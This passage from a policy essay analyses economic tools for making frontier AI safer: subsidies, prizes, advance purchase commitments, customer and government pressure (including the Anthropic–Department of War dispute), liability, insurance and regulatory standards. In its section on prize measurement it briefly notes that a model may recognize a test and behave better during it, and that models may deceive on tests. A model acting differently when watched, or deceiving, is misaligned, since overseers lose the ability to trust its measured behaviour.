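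A certified subsidy avoids this problem by paying for a level of safety instead of an amount of spending. The developer has to meet the threshold after it gets the money, so it can't qualify on its past record and then speed up. For the same reason, a certified subsidy is safer than choosing a careful developer to help. Any developer that meets the threshold can get the money, including one that used to be reckless.

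A developer can still turn down a subsidy or prize, and the one that does may be the one that worries everybody else. A penalty would apply to that developer too. Jensen suggests that developers might welcome penalties, because each may prefer a world in which everyone is careful but be unwilling to go first. A severe penalty would assure each developer that the others won't cheat.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found a drawback to punishing careless teams. In their model, two teams race, and a careful team can give up some of its own speed to slow down a careless rival or speed up a careful one. If careless teams move 1.5 times as fast, competition leads to too much risk when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams do better overall by taking the risk, so punishing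 it only slows useful progress. Rewards don't have this drawback. But a setback in this model hurts only the team that took the risk. If a disaster also hurt the public, caution would be worthwhile at far lower risks, and excessive punishment would be less of a concern.

Certified subsidies and penalties both need a trustworthy auditor. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that auditors have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them.

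### Tax credits, relabelling and rich companies

Most of the policies that advocates have drafted are safety-only subsidies. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a 25% tax credit for safety and security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with some exceptions for security, and maintain a public policy on managing risks. The credit would expire after ten years.

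The requirement to beat last year's spending is meant to avoid paying companies for work they already do, but it can also reward them for cutting safety spending and then restoring it. If the credit covers only the increase, a developer that raises its safety spending from $100 million to $140 million gets $10 million, then nothing the following year unless it spends more than $140 million. A developer that alternated between $100 million and $140 million would collect $10 million every second year, while one that kept spending $140 million would collect it only once. Measuring increases from a fixed starting year would remove most of this incentive.

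Companies could also relabel ordinary product work as safety research. ARI's list of qualifying research includes data privacy and collaboration between people and AI, which companies work on for commercial reasons. Even alignment is hard to separate from product development. For example, an honest accountant could classify the cost of training from human feedback as either one.

Arbel (2026), a law professor who favors subsidies for safety research, writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that the most serious objection to them is the difficulty of telling safety research from capability research. Arbel replies that audits can help, and that developers, which already invest heavily in capabilities, would gain little from elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy and could damage their reputations. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about diverted money, but a developer could also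 leave its research unchanged and relabel capability work as safety work on its tax return.

Subsidizing leading AI developers would give taxpayers' money to some of the richest companies in the world. Innovation subsidies often work by helping firms that can't borrow. Garber (2025) compared Brazilian firms that narrowly won research subsidies with firms that narrowly missed them. Fourteen years later, the winners were 59% larger, and the effect was strongest among small, young firms that faced high borrowing costs. The winners grew mostly by making local versions of foreign goods rather than by inventing at the frontier. Leading AI developers can raise billions of dollars, so a subsidy wouldn't help them in this way.

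Arbel argues that the purpose of subsidies is to change how developers divide their money, not to give them more of it. His precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies tax credits for work on rare diseases. These companies weren't short of money either, but regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but Arbel reports that the team got only 1% to 2%, which suggests that there is room for a similar shift toward safety.

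In the drug precedent, regulators check what each drug treats and whether it works, so a company can't relabel a headache pill as a treatment for a rare disease. AI safety has no comparable test of whether a research project reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

A tax credit for safety spending would be cheap. *Racing to Safety*, by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, says that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. If a developer spends $5 billion on capabilities and $100 million on safety, a 25% credit on all its safety spending would cost the government $25 million. That is only 0.5% of the capabilities budget, so the credit wouldn't do much to offset the pressure to compete. The paper also proposes taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety programs. This would work like a penalty and may matter more than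 the credit.

### The refrigerator prize

Prizes avoid some of these problems because the sponsor pays for a result. In the early 1990s, a group of 24 American electric utilities offered a prize to the refrigerator industry, which was about as concentrated as frontier AI. Five manufacturers sold roughly 96% of the country's refrigerators, according to Collier, Shannon & Scott (1992), the law firm that asked the Justice Department whether the plan was acceptable under antitrust law.

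The utilities wanted their customers to use less electricity, because building power plants was expensive and state regulators rewarded savings. The timing was also good, because manufacturers already had to redesign their refrigerators to remove CFCs, which governments were phasing out. The utilities offered more than $30 million to a single winner, whose refrigerator had to contain no CFCs and use at least 25% less electricity than the 1993 federal standard allowed.

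The manufacturer bore most of the risk. The utilities would pay it only as it delivered refrigerators to shops in their areas, and it couldn't charge shops more than it charged for a comparable older model. Fourteen manufacturers submitted proposals, and Whirlpool won in June 1993 with a design that beat the standard by 29.7%. It promised to deliver 250,000 units, so the payment came to about $120 a unit. The Los Angeles Times' *A Cool $30 Million* reported an estimate that each refrigerator would save its owner $300 to $500 in electricity over its lifetime.

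Lee and Conger (1996) evaluated the program for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Market Transformation*. Whirlpool was producing the refrigerator more than 18 months before the deadline for removing CFCs. Many of the technologies were already under development, but the company said the prize brought them into production much earlier than planned. Frigidaire, the other finalist, used some of the technology from its losing entry in other products.

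The other manufacturers may have responded too. In mid-1993, no major manufacturer made a refrigerator that beat the new standard by 25%. By January 1996, shops could choose from more than 75 such models, all free of CFCs. Lee and Conger thought that Amana and General Electric were competing directly with Whirlpool's model, although most manufacturers told them that the prize had little lasting effect.

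The prize had less effect on the average refrigerator. Among large side-by-side models, average electricity use fell by 45% between 1988 and 1996, and almost half of that improvement came when the 1993 standard took effect. Efficiency improved by roughly 5% a year both before the standard and after the prize.

Selling the winning refrigerator was harder than designing it. It made up about 14% of sales in its category at the shops that carried it, but some dealers said that sales dropped after the first year. Lee and Conger estimated that it would have had 30% of sales at the same price as similar models, and that each additional $100 would have reduced that share by about ten percentage points. Some dealers charged $150 to $400 more, even though the utilities were already paying Whirlpool. Outside the utilities' areas, Whirlpool sold a nearly identical model for $1,500 without the payment.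 BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators* reported that the company soon suspended those sales because too few people bought it.

This is fairly good evidence that a prize can get one of a few large companies to finish and release a technology early. It is less encouraging for AI safety, because the utilities needed only some refrigerators to improve. If one AI developer wins a prize for a safer model, its rivals' models remain as dangerous as before. The contest model also suggests a large cash prize might lead those rivals to hurry.

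Lee and Conger suggest future programs could reward every product that reaches a set level, partly because it is risky to rely on one producer. They admit this might advance the technology less. The case for several winners is stronger for AI, because a prize that each developer can win doesn't put any of them behind the others.

### Paying for a vaccine in advance

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that meets a specification, made before the product exists. The economist Michael Kremer proposed the idea for vaccines in 2000. Without a commitment, a company that has spent heavily on a vaccine for poor countries has to negotiate with buyers who know it can't get its money back. They can push the price down to little more than the cost of production, and a company that expects this won't invest. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market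 Commitments for New Vaccines*, call this a hold-up problem, which a promise to pay a set price can solve.

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. The money topped up the price of each dose until it ran out. BioPharm International reported that in the first contracts, GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years at $3.50 a dose. They received another $3.50 a dose for about a fifth of the doses, which made the average price about $4.20, far less than rich countries paid.

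By 2020, companies had developed three vaccines and health workers had immunized more than 150 million children, saving an estimated 700,000 lives (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*). It isn't clear how much of this would have happened without the advance market commitment. One vaccine was already on sale when donors made the commitment. GSK won European approval for its vaccine in March 2009 and soon opened a $411 million factory in Singapore (Snyder, 2011), so its research was nearly finished before it signed a contract. The commitment probably did more to get companies to build factories and supply poor countries than to get them to invent vaccines.

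The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines did little to increase competition. Four companies expressed interest in 2009, but GSK and Pfizer were the only manufacturers until December 2019. MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the charity Doctors Without Borders, calculated that the two received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. The Serum Institute of India was awarded $75 million in 2020. The campaign argues that the designers knew too little about production costs to bargain well, and that most of the money was in effect a subsidy to two large companies.

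Both assessments can be right. A buyer facing two sellers that know their own costs will probably overpay. But if the commitment was responsible for even a tenth of the lives saved, the fund paid about $21,000 for each of those lives, excluding the base price of the vaccines. Few health programs in rich countries save lives for so little money.

A government that promised to pay for safer frontier AI would also face a few sellers who know their costs better than it does. It would know less about what it was buying than the funders of the pneumococcal vaccine did. Kremer and colleagues find that the best design for such a commitment depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. The vaccine was close, and regulators already knew how to test it, whereas much AI safety research is still at an early stage.

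### What an AI safety prize could measure

*Safe AI Made in the EU* (Rehse and Valet, 2024), a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, proposes that the European Union define a series of safety milestones for AI models. The first developer to reach each one would win a set payment, and the others could compete for the next. The brief's example of a measure is how often a model gets facts right when a user explicitly asks it to.

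One proposal for AI safety prizes would require good performance as well as safety, because the safest model is one that never answers. It would also have testers attack each model in many different ways, because developers learn to pass any fixed test. If a prize rewarded models for avoiding certain words, for example, developers could remove the words and leave the dangerous content.

Under one proposal for setting the size of the prize, developers would register in advance, and the organizers would ask a random group of them for the smallest reward that would make them compete and the price they would pay for AI chips. Each developer would then be offered chips at the price named by another that had asked for a similar reward. A developer that exaggerated the reward it needed would probably be matched with one that valued chips more highly, and so would be offered a higher price.

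Rehse and Valet acknowledge that developers might collude to push rewards up. This seems a serious problem with only a handful of frontier developers, because three companies can coordinate their answers far more easily than fifty. A random group of three may also contain nobody with similar needs. Opening the prize to universities and smaller firms would help, if they have a realistic chance of winning.

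Factual accuracy is practical to measure, but customers already reward it. Catastrophic failures are much harder to test for because they should be very rare. If a model passes 30,000 independent tests without a failure, the organizers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day could still fail 100,000 times daily. The tests also have to resemble real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it.

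Prizes look more promising for narrower problems. Organizers could reward a tool that writes reliable software patches, testing it on flaws they have kept secret and checking that each patch blocks every known attack. They could also supply models and reward training methods that reduce those models' deception on hidden tests. Anyone could enter, so the small number of frontier developers wouldn't limit the competition.

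Developers might still ignore the winning method. The refrigerator prize dealt with this by paying for each unit delivered, and *A Taxonomy of Technology Prizes and Contests* cites it as an example of rewarding a technology's spread as well as its invention. An AI prize could similarly hold back part of the money until developers use the method. With five developers there would be only five such payments, and it would make sense for the last to be the largest, since the last developer to adopt the method may be the most dangerous.

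### The case for catalytic regulation

Arbel calls tax credits, prizes and similar rewards "catalytic regulation," in contrast to mandates and penalties. He proposes tax credits for research and for customers who buy certified AI systems, preference in government purchasing, and public honors such as a presidential medal for safety research. He would also let developers patent safety methods if they license them to everyone at modest rates. A developer could then earn something from a discovery without keeping it from its rivals.

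His case is partly political. Writing in April 2026, he saw little support in Washington for rules that might slow American companies in a race with China, whereas legislators could present a tax credit as an investment in American leadership. He also argues that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Rewards could produce better methods and tests, which courts and regulators could later treat as the standard of reasonable care.

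The refrigerator prize supports that last argument. Lee and Conger quote a participant in the negotiations over the next federal efficiency standard, who said people there cited the winning model as evidence that companies could make an efficient, CFC-free refrigerator at a reasonable cost. The prize may have improved more refrigerators through that standard than through Whirlpool's own sales.

Arbel's favorite example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let other carmakers use. Ford had offered seat belts for $9 three years earlier and found that they didn't help it compete with Chevrolet. Volvo built a reputation for safety that lasted for decades, so Arbel is right that a company can profit from being careful. But federal law required seat belts in new passenger cars from 1968, so the example doesn't show that all carmakers would have fitted them without a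 law.

Arbel has more hope for prestige than most economists do. The Baldrige Award, an American prize for quality in business, carries no money, yet a study commissioned by the government's standards institute estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a federal safety recognition program have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. Both figures probably overstate the programs' effects, since well-run companies are more likely to take part. Still, honors cost little, and AI researchers compete hard for recognition. Arbel thinks prestige is difficult to game because a developer can't consistently fake technical achievement, but that requires judges who can tell a safer model from one that is only better at passing tests.

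Arbel also claims that catalytic regulation has little downside. The contest model gives some reason to doubt this, because in many of its cases a moderate subsidy to one developer makes a disaster more likely. Most of his proposals are open to every developer and tied to safety, which reduces this risk. The risk is greatest for rewards, such as a large cash prize or a big government contract, that go to a single company to spend however it likes.

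## Pressure from customers, government buyers and insurers

Subsidies and prizes use public money, but customers who want safer AI could in principle pay for it themselves. Frontier developers have many customers, and a developer that loses business over a fault has a reason to fix it. How much this pressure helps depends on which dangers customers will pay to avoid.

### Who pays for a chatbot's mistakes

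*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this pressure mathematically. One provider offers a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking. Tsoy assumes that the agency faces penalties and reputational damage for these mistakes, and that the provider faces no direct losses.

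The decisions come in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

unit cost = a + b / N^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive accidents are, and N is the amount of safety data behind the firm's version of the model. β is how quickly more data prevents accidents. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents. Both sides contribute to N:

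N = firm's own examples + (provider's examples)^ρ

The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data fits any one firm's work less well than the firm's own data does. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own, but the provider's examples also help every other agency.

Suppose five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1). A firm with fewer accidents can charge less and win customers from the others. With these numbers, 57 cents of every extra dollar it earns this way comes out of its rivals' profits, so each firm values safety 2.3 times as much as the industry as a whole does. If β is 0.5, each firm ends up with about 76% more safety data than would maximize the industry's combined profit.

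The five firms invest too much in safety from the industry's point of view, but slightly too little once the benefit to consumers from cheaper products is counted as well. This broader measure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition doesn't always help, because a firm with many rivals sells less and so gains less from making each sale safer.

The provider has no accidents to pay for, but clients can still put pressure on it to improve safety because it can charge them more for a safer model. Bargaining splits the gain between them. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription, the provider keeps half. It would then refuse to spend $1 million on safety work that saves its clients $1.5 million, since it would get back only $750,000. With ρ at 0.5, and clients doing some safety training of their own, the provider does about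 a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry.

The clients would be willing to pay for the rest of the safety training together, but each negotiates alone and would benefit from whatever the others paid for. The provider invests even less in safety training when it charges by the token instead of by subscription, because the fee discourages clients from using the model and leaves less profit to share. The shortfall isn't certain, though. If clients leave all the safety training to the provider, competition between them raises what they will pay for it, which can make up for the provider's smaller share.

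Tsoy also finds that clients do less safety work when the provider does more. Suppose an agency wants 500 examples' worth of safety work and the provider contributes 100, so the agency adds 400. If a regulator makes the provider triple its contribution to 300, the agency adds only 200 and its chatbot is no safer than before. Safety improves only if the provider contributes more than the 500 the agency wanted. A very strict rule could push the provider out of the market. A subsidy to the provider avoids that risk and could make up for the clients' failure to pay jointly, but a small subsidy would not improve safety, because clients would again cut back.

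### Harms that customers don't pay for

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers smaller errors, and assumes that these become predictably rarer as safety data grows and that a client who buys a safer AI model has fewer accidents. Neither assumption suits a catastrophe, which may never have happened before and could hurt people who have nothing to do with the AI model.

A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion a year to the world. A bank that would lose $100 million in the catastrophe should pay at most $100,000 a year for it. Even $100,000 is optimistic, because the bank would suffer the same loss whichever developer caused the catastrophe. Switching to a more careful developer protects the bank only if it changes how developers behave, and one bank's business is unlikely to be enough.

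Solar power has the same gap, but lower bills and rebates gave households other reasons to buy panels. Similarly, AI customers would adopt a model that was safer for the world if it was also better for them, as they did with models trained on human feedback.

Some of what customers want could also help reduce catastrophic risk. A bank that lets an AI agent move money will insist that the agent obey instructions, and the developer may learn something about controlling more capable systems in meeting that demand. Customer pressure is weakest for failures that customers never see and for models that a developer uses only in its own research.

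### The Pentagon as a customer

A government could refuse to buy models that fail safety tests, or offer advance purchase commitments for models that pass. It may have more reason to do this than private customers, because it is supposed to care about harm to all its citizens. But in 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used its position as a buyer to demand fewer restrictions on AI.

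Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what happened next, beginning with facts that are mostly undisputed.

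Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and couldn't change or shut down a model once the department had it. While the limits were in place, the department granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million over two years.

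That fall, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written existing surveillance law without AI in mind.

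On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain designation to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The department made the designation official on March 3. The next morning, the department's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

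The department had a serious argument that elected governments have a better claim than companies to set limits on how the military uses AI. Its spokesman said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. On this account, the disagreement was about who sets the limits. A military also has practical reasons to avoid a supplier whose permission it might need during an operation. The department's negotiator said that Anthropic had proposed real-time calls to approve exceptions to its limits.

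Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) covers the second decision, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* follows that case to November.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
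| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the department, 2–1 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, the department had no real basis for fearing sabotage | Yes, its limits and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in operations |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished public criticism | No violation |
| Due process | The government gave Anthropic no proper chance to respond | No violation |
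| What followed | Still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13 |

The courts also differed on what caused the designation. The district court blamed Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court said the company's refusal prompted it, in an April order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The dissenting appeals judge wrote that openly enforcing restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers. The panel's decision may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018.

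Whichever side wins, the dispute shows that a large buyer can pressure a developer to drop safety limits as well as to adopt them. The department did vet Anthropic for a year and a half and, with cloud companies, test each new model before approving it. Those checks protect the department itself, while the two limits it rejected would mostly protect other people, such as Americans whose data an agency might collect. Like the bank, the department was more willing to guard against harms it would bear itself. The parallel is imperfect because an unreliable weapon could also kill the department's own soldiers.

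The department's power came mainly from its effect on Anthropic's other customers rather than from its own purchases. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue, but the company feared losing several billion dollars in 2026 if the full ban on contractors stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

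A government could use the same power to make AI safer by requiring its contractors to use only models that pass certain tests. It would probably need a clear law to do this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported in April that the narrower designation keeps contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts.

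Having few suppliers affects both sides. The department could turn to other developers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. One company's refusal therefore does little to prevent a use that its rivals will allow. But the government found it hard to do without a leading developer. In April, senior White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, and according to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency had begun deploying the model.

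The dispute is much weaker evidence of whether a government would pay for safer training methods, because it concerned what a customer may do with a finished model and the demand came from one department under one administration.

### Liability as a price on harm

Customers ignore harm to outsiders, but a court can make a developer pay for it. Liability works somewhat like a carbon price because it lets the company find the cheapest way to avoid harm. In Tsoy's model, larger fines for accidents raise b, which leads to more safety training, but the fines also reduce profits and may slow adoption. Liability, like other penalties, applies even to a reckless developer.

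The main difference is when the company pays. A power plant pays for each ton of carbon dioxide it emits, and nobody has to prove that a particular ton caused a particular flood. An AI developer pays only after an accident, and only if somebody can show that its model was responsible, so a developer that takes large risks pays nothing if no accident happens.

The limit on what a company can pay weakens its incentive to prevent catastrophes. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $1 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the developer. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, a developer that cares only about profit won't buy it.

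The lawsuits that states filed against OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of which harms reach the courts first. They mainly concern harm to ChatGPT users, including children. Families have also sued the company, alleging that the chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide. OpenAI says it has built protections for young users.

These alleged harms are serious enough to give OpenAI a reason to change its product. Liability can do more here than customers can alone, since a parent choosing a chatbot has no good way to test how it would respond to a suicidal teenager. But a lawsuit of this kind is possible only after someone has been harmed. If a developer skips a test for dangerous biological abilities, the omission may harm no one for years and then harm a great many people.

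### What an insurer would need to know

Insurance could turn a possible future liability into a yearly expense. If the law required the developer in the last example to insure itself against $300 billion of damage, a fair premium at a 1% risk would be $3 billion a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $1.5 billion a year, enough to justify the $1 billion safeguard.

This works only if the insurer notices that the risk has fallen. Otherwise the premium stays the same, and the developer has less reason to be careful because the insurer covers its losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout therefore asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. For that to happen, there has to be a problem for insurers to correct, such as companies that can't pay for the damage they do or founders who are too optimistic, and insurers have to be able and willing to correct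 it.

Insurers can press companies to be more careful by charging careless ones more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them. Some have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. Skeptics cite insurers that set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information that might be used against them in lawsuits. According to Trout, the effect of insurance depends on who buys it, what kind of risk it covers, what kind of insurer sells it and how the market is organized.

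An insurer of frontier AI would have few policyholders, which makes the risk hard to spread. If five developers each paid $3 billion a year, the insurer would collect $15 billion, and one $300 billion claim would use up 20 years of premiums. If each developer had a 1% chance per year of causing such a claim, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one in the first ten years, when the insurer would have collected at most half the money it needed. A car insurer avoids this problem because it can predict roughly how many of its million drivers will crash. An AI insurer would need a lot of outside capital or a government guarantee, and a guarantee would give it less reason to be strict with developers.

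There is also very little loss data. Suppose five developers go ten years without a catastrophe. The chance of this is 61% if each has a 1% risk per year, and 95% if each has a 0.1% risk per year. After a decade, the insurer could therefore barely distinguish safe developers from ones that were ten times as dangerous, and the models would have changed many times by then. It would have to set premiums by inspecting developers and studying near misses. With only five customers, it could at least inspect each one closely.

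Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but not if governments leave it to the market. Trout proposes that the law require developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, preferably through a single specialized insurer that the developers own together. A single insurer would not have to cut prices to win customers. Because the developers would share the cost of one another's accidents, each would have a reason to want the others inspected. Trout would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since the company would still bear the risk. The scheme would work best with liability rules that don't require victims to prove carelessness, or that direct all claims to one party.

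Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund the research but might well gain from a requirement to buy AI insurance. The proposal still suits an industry with few developers better than most proposals do, because it requires every developer to take part. An insurer that refused to cover a reckless developer could in effect stop it from operating. That is a lot of power to give a company owned by the developer's competitors, who might use it to keep out a safer newcomer or agree to be lenient with one another.

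Insurance also can't make anyone pay for damage beyond what the policy and the developer's own assets cover. In the example, the developer and its insurer could pay $400 billion of the $1 trillion in damage, so neither has a financial reason to prevent the rest. In the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. A government that wants developers to guard against those outcomes would have to require specific precautions, whatever the insurer charges.

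## Standards written for an industry of few firms

Customers and insurers don't insist on precautions that do little to protect them, so a government that wants those precautions has to require them by law. This is easier when few companies have to comply. In 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency set exhaust limits for 1975 cars after hearing from five American manufacturers, several foreign ones and their suppliers. Frontier AI is about as concentrated. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten developers in the United States.

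Regulating the users of AI takes far more work. Until March 2025, Texas legislators were considering a bill that would have made companies write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or medical care. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

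The drawback of having few firms is that each one can influence the rule. A government won't relax a building standard because one household has put off buying a heat pump, but if one of three big carmakers has no compliant car ready when a deadline arrives, the government has to choose between delaying the rule and closing factories. The carmaker knows this years in advance, when it is deciding how much effort to put into meeting the standard.

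### When the regulator can change the standard

A technology-forcing standard is a legal requirement that existing products cannot meet, set to make firms innovate. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) explains that such a standard usually consists of a criterion and a test, and leaves firms to choose the device. The best-known American example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. The Supreme Court upheld the approach in 1976, after an electricity company objected that no feasible technology could meet the limits.

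Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, modeled how firms respond to a standard that the regulator might change later:

1. The regulator announces a standard.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on finding cheaper ways to meet it.
3. The regulator looks at what the firms have achieved and resets the standard to whatever now serves society best.
4. The firms make their products and compete for customers.

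Most regulators can't rule out tightening a standard later, because they can't bind their successors. This gives a firm a reason to hold back. If it finds a cheap way to cut pollution, the regulator will tighten the standard and the firm will lose much of what it gained. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

A firm with competitors also has a reason to innovate more. A tighter standard raises everyone's costs, and if it raises a rival's costs by enough, the innovator comes out ahead. For two firms selling the same product, with demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, each firm's profit is proportional to:

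(A − 2 × own unit cost + rival's unit cost)²

A is the highest price that any customer would pay. Suppose a tighter standard adds $10 to the innovator's unit cost. If it adds $25 to the rival's, the total in brackets rises by $5 and the innovator gains. If it adds only $15 to the rival's, the total falls by $5 and the innovator would rather keep the old standard. With two firms, the innovator gains only if the rival's cost rises more than twice as much as its own. With five, the other four firms' costs have to rise more than 1.25 times as much on average, although one firm's research is then probably less likely to change the regulator's mind.

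In Puller's example, the standard is the share of pollution that firms must remove from each unit they make. The last column compares the benefit to society with the most a planner could achieve by choosing both the standard and the research.

| | Final standard | Innovation | Share of possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, regulator bound by its first standard | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One firm, regulator free to change it | 77% | 0.00 | 83% |
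| Two firms, regulator bound by its first standard | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, regulator free to change it | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist facing a flexible regulator does no research, because the regulator will then set a weaker standard. This tactic fails with two firms, because if one holds back on research, the other can innovate and gain a cost advantage.

Competition helps this much only under two conditions. First, the innovator must be able to keep its discovery to itself. If 40% of each firm's technology leaks to the other, innovation in the example halves, and at 80% it stops. Second, the gap between the firms' compliance costs must be large, but not too large. When the second firm finds compliance only somewhat harder than the first does, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, so the first firm has almost no reason to innovate more. When the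 second firm's basic compliance cost is about 2.4 to 3.2 times the first's, the first firm innovates heavily, the regulator sets a very strict standard and the second firm leaves the market. Above that range, the regulator does best by not regulating.

These thresholds come from one set of invented numbers, and Puller warns that the results are sensitive to them, but the basic conflict between the two incentives doesn't depend on those numbers. A pollution tax reverses both incentives, because a regulator can lower the tax once cleaning up gets cheap. A firm that innovates then gets a lower tax bill, but so do its rivals.

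Puller gives Whirlpool, which won the refrigerator prize, as an example of a firm trying to raise its rivals' costs. Whirlpool lobbied for stricter efficiency standards after investing heavily in efficient designs, and a vice president at rival Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon.

### Carmakers and the catalytic converter

American carmakers once removed the threat from innovative rivals by sharing their patents on pollution controls through their trade association. In a confidential memorandum, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), Justice Department lawyers alleged that the companies had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing the devices. The lawyers wrote that, with the patents shared, no company had to fear that a competitor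 would own a device that later became compulsory. In Puller's terms, each company's innovations leaked fully to its rivals. A manager at the chemical company DuPont reported in 1962 that each carmaker was reluctant to spend much and wanted only to "just barely solve the problem at the minimum cost."

Chrysler nearly broke with the rest of the industry in 1964. It had a cleaner engine system that it could have put into production, and Los Angeles County announced that it would buy only Chryslers wherever possible. According to a Ford employee's report of a meeting that February, Chrysler's management regretted how far things had gone. The industry told California that it would fit exhaust controls to 1967 models, while an internal document recommended keeping that date as the "public posture" and preparing for 1966. The companies moved to 1966 only when the state was about to make the devices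 compulsory. The case ended in a consent decree in 1969, so the allegations never went to trial.

The 1970 law required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by a similar amount a year later. A carmaker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, but the head of the EPA could suspend the limits for one year if the companies had made good-faith efforts and the technology still wasn't available. In *Establishing the State of the Art*, Vinsel describes this as a safety valve.

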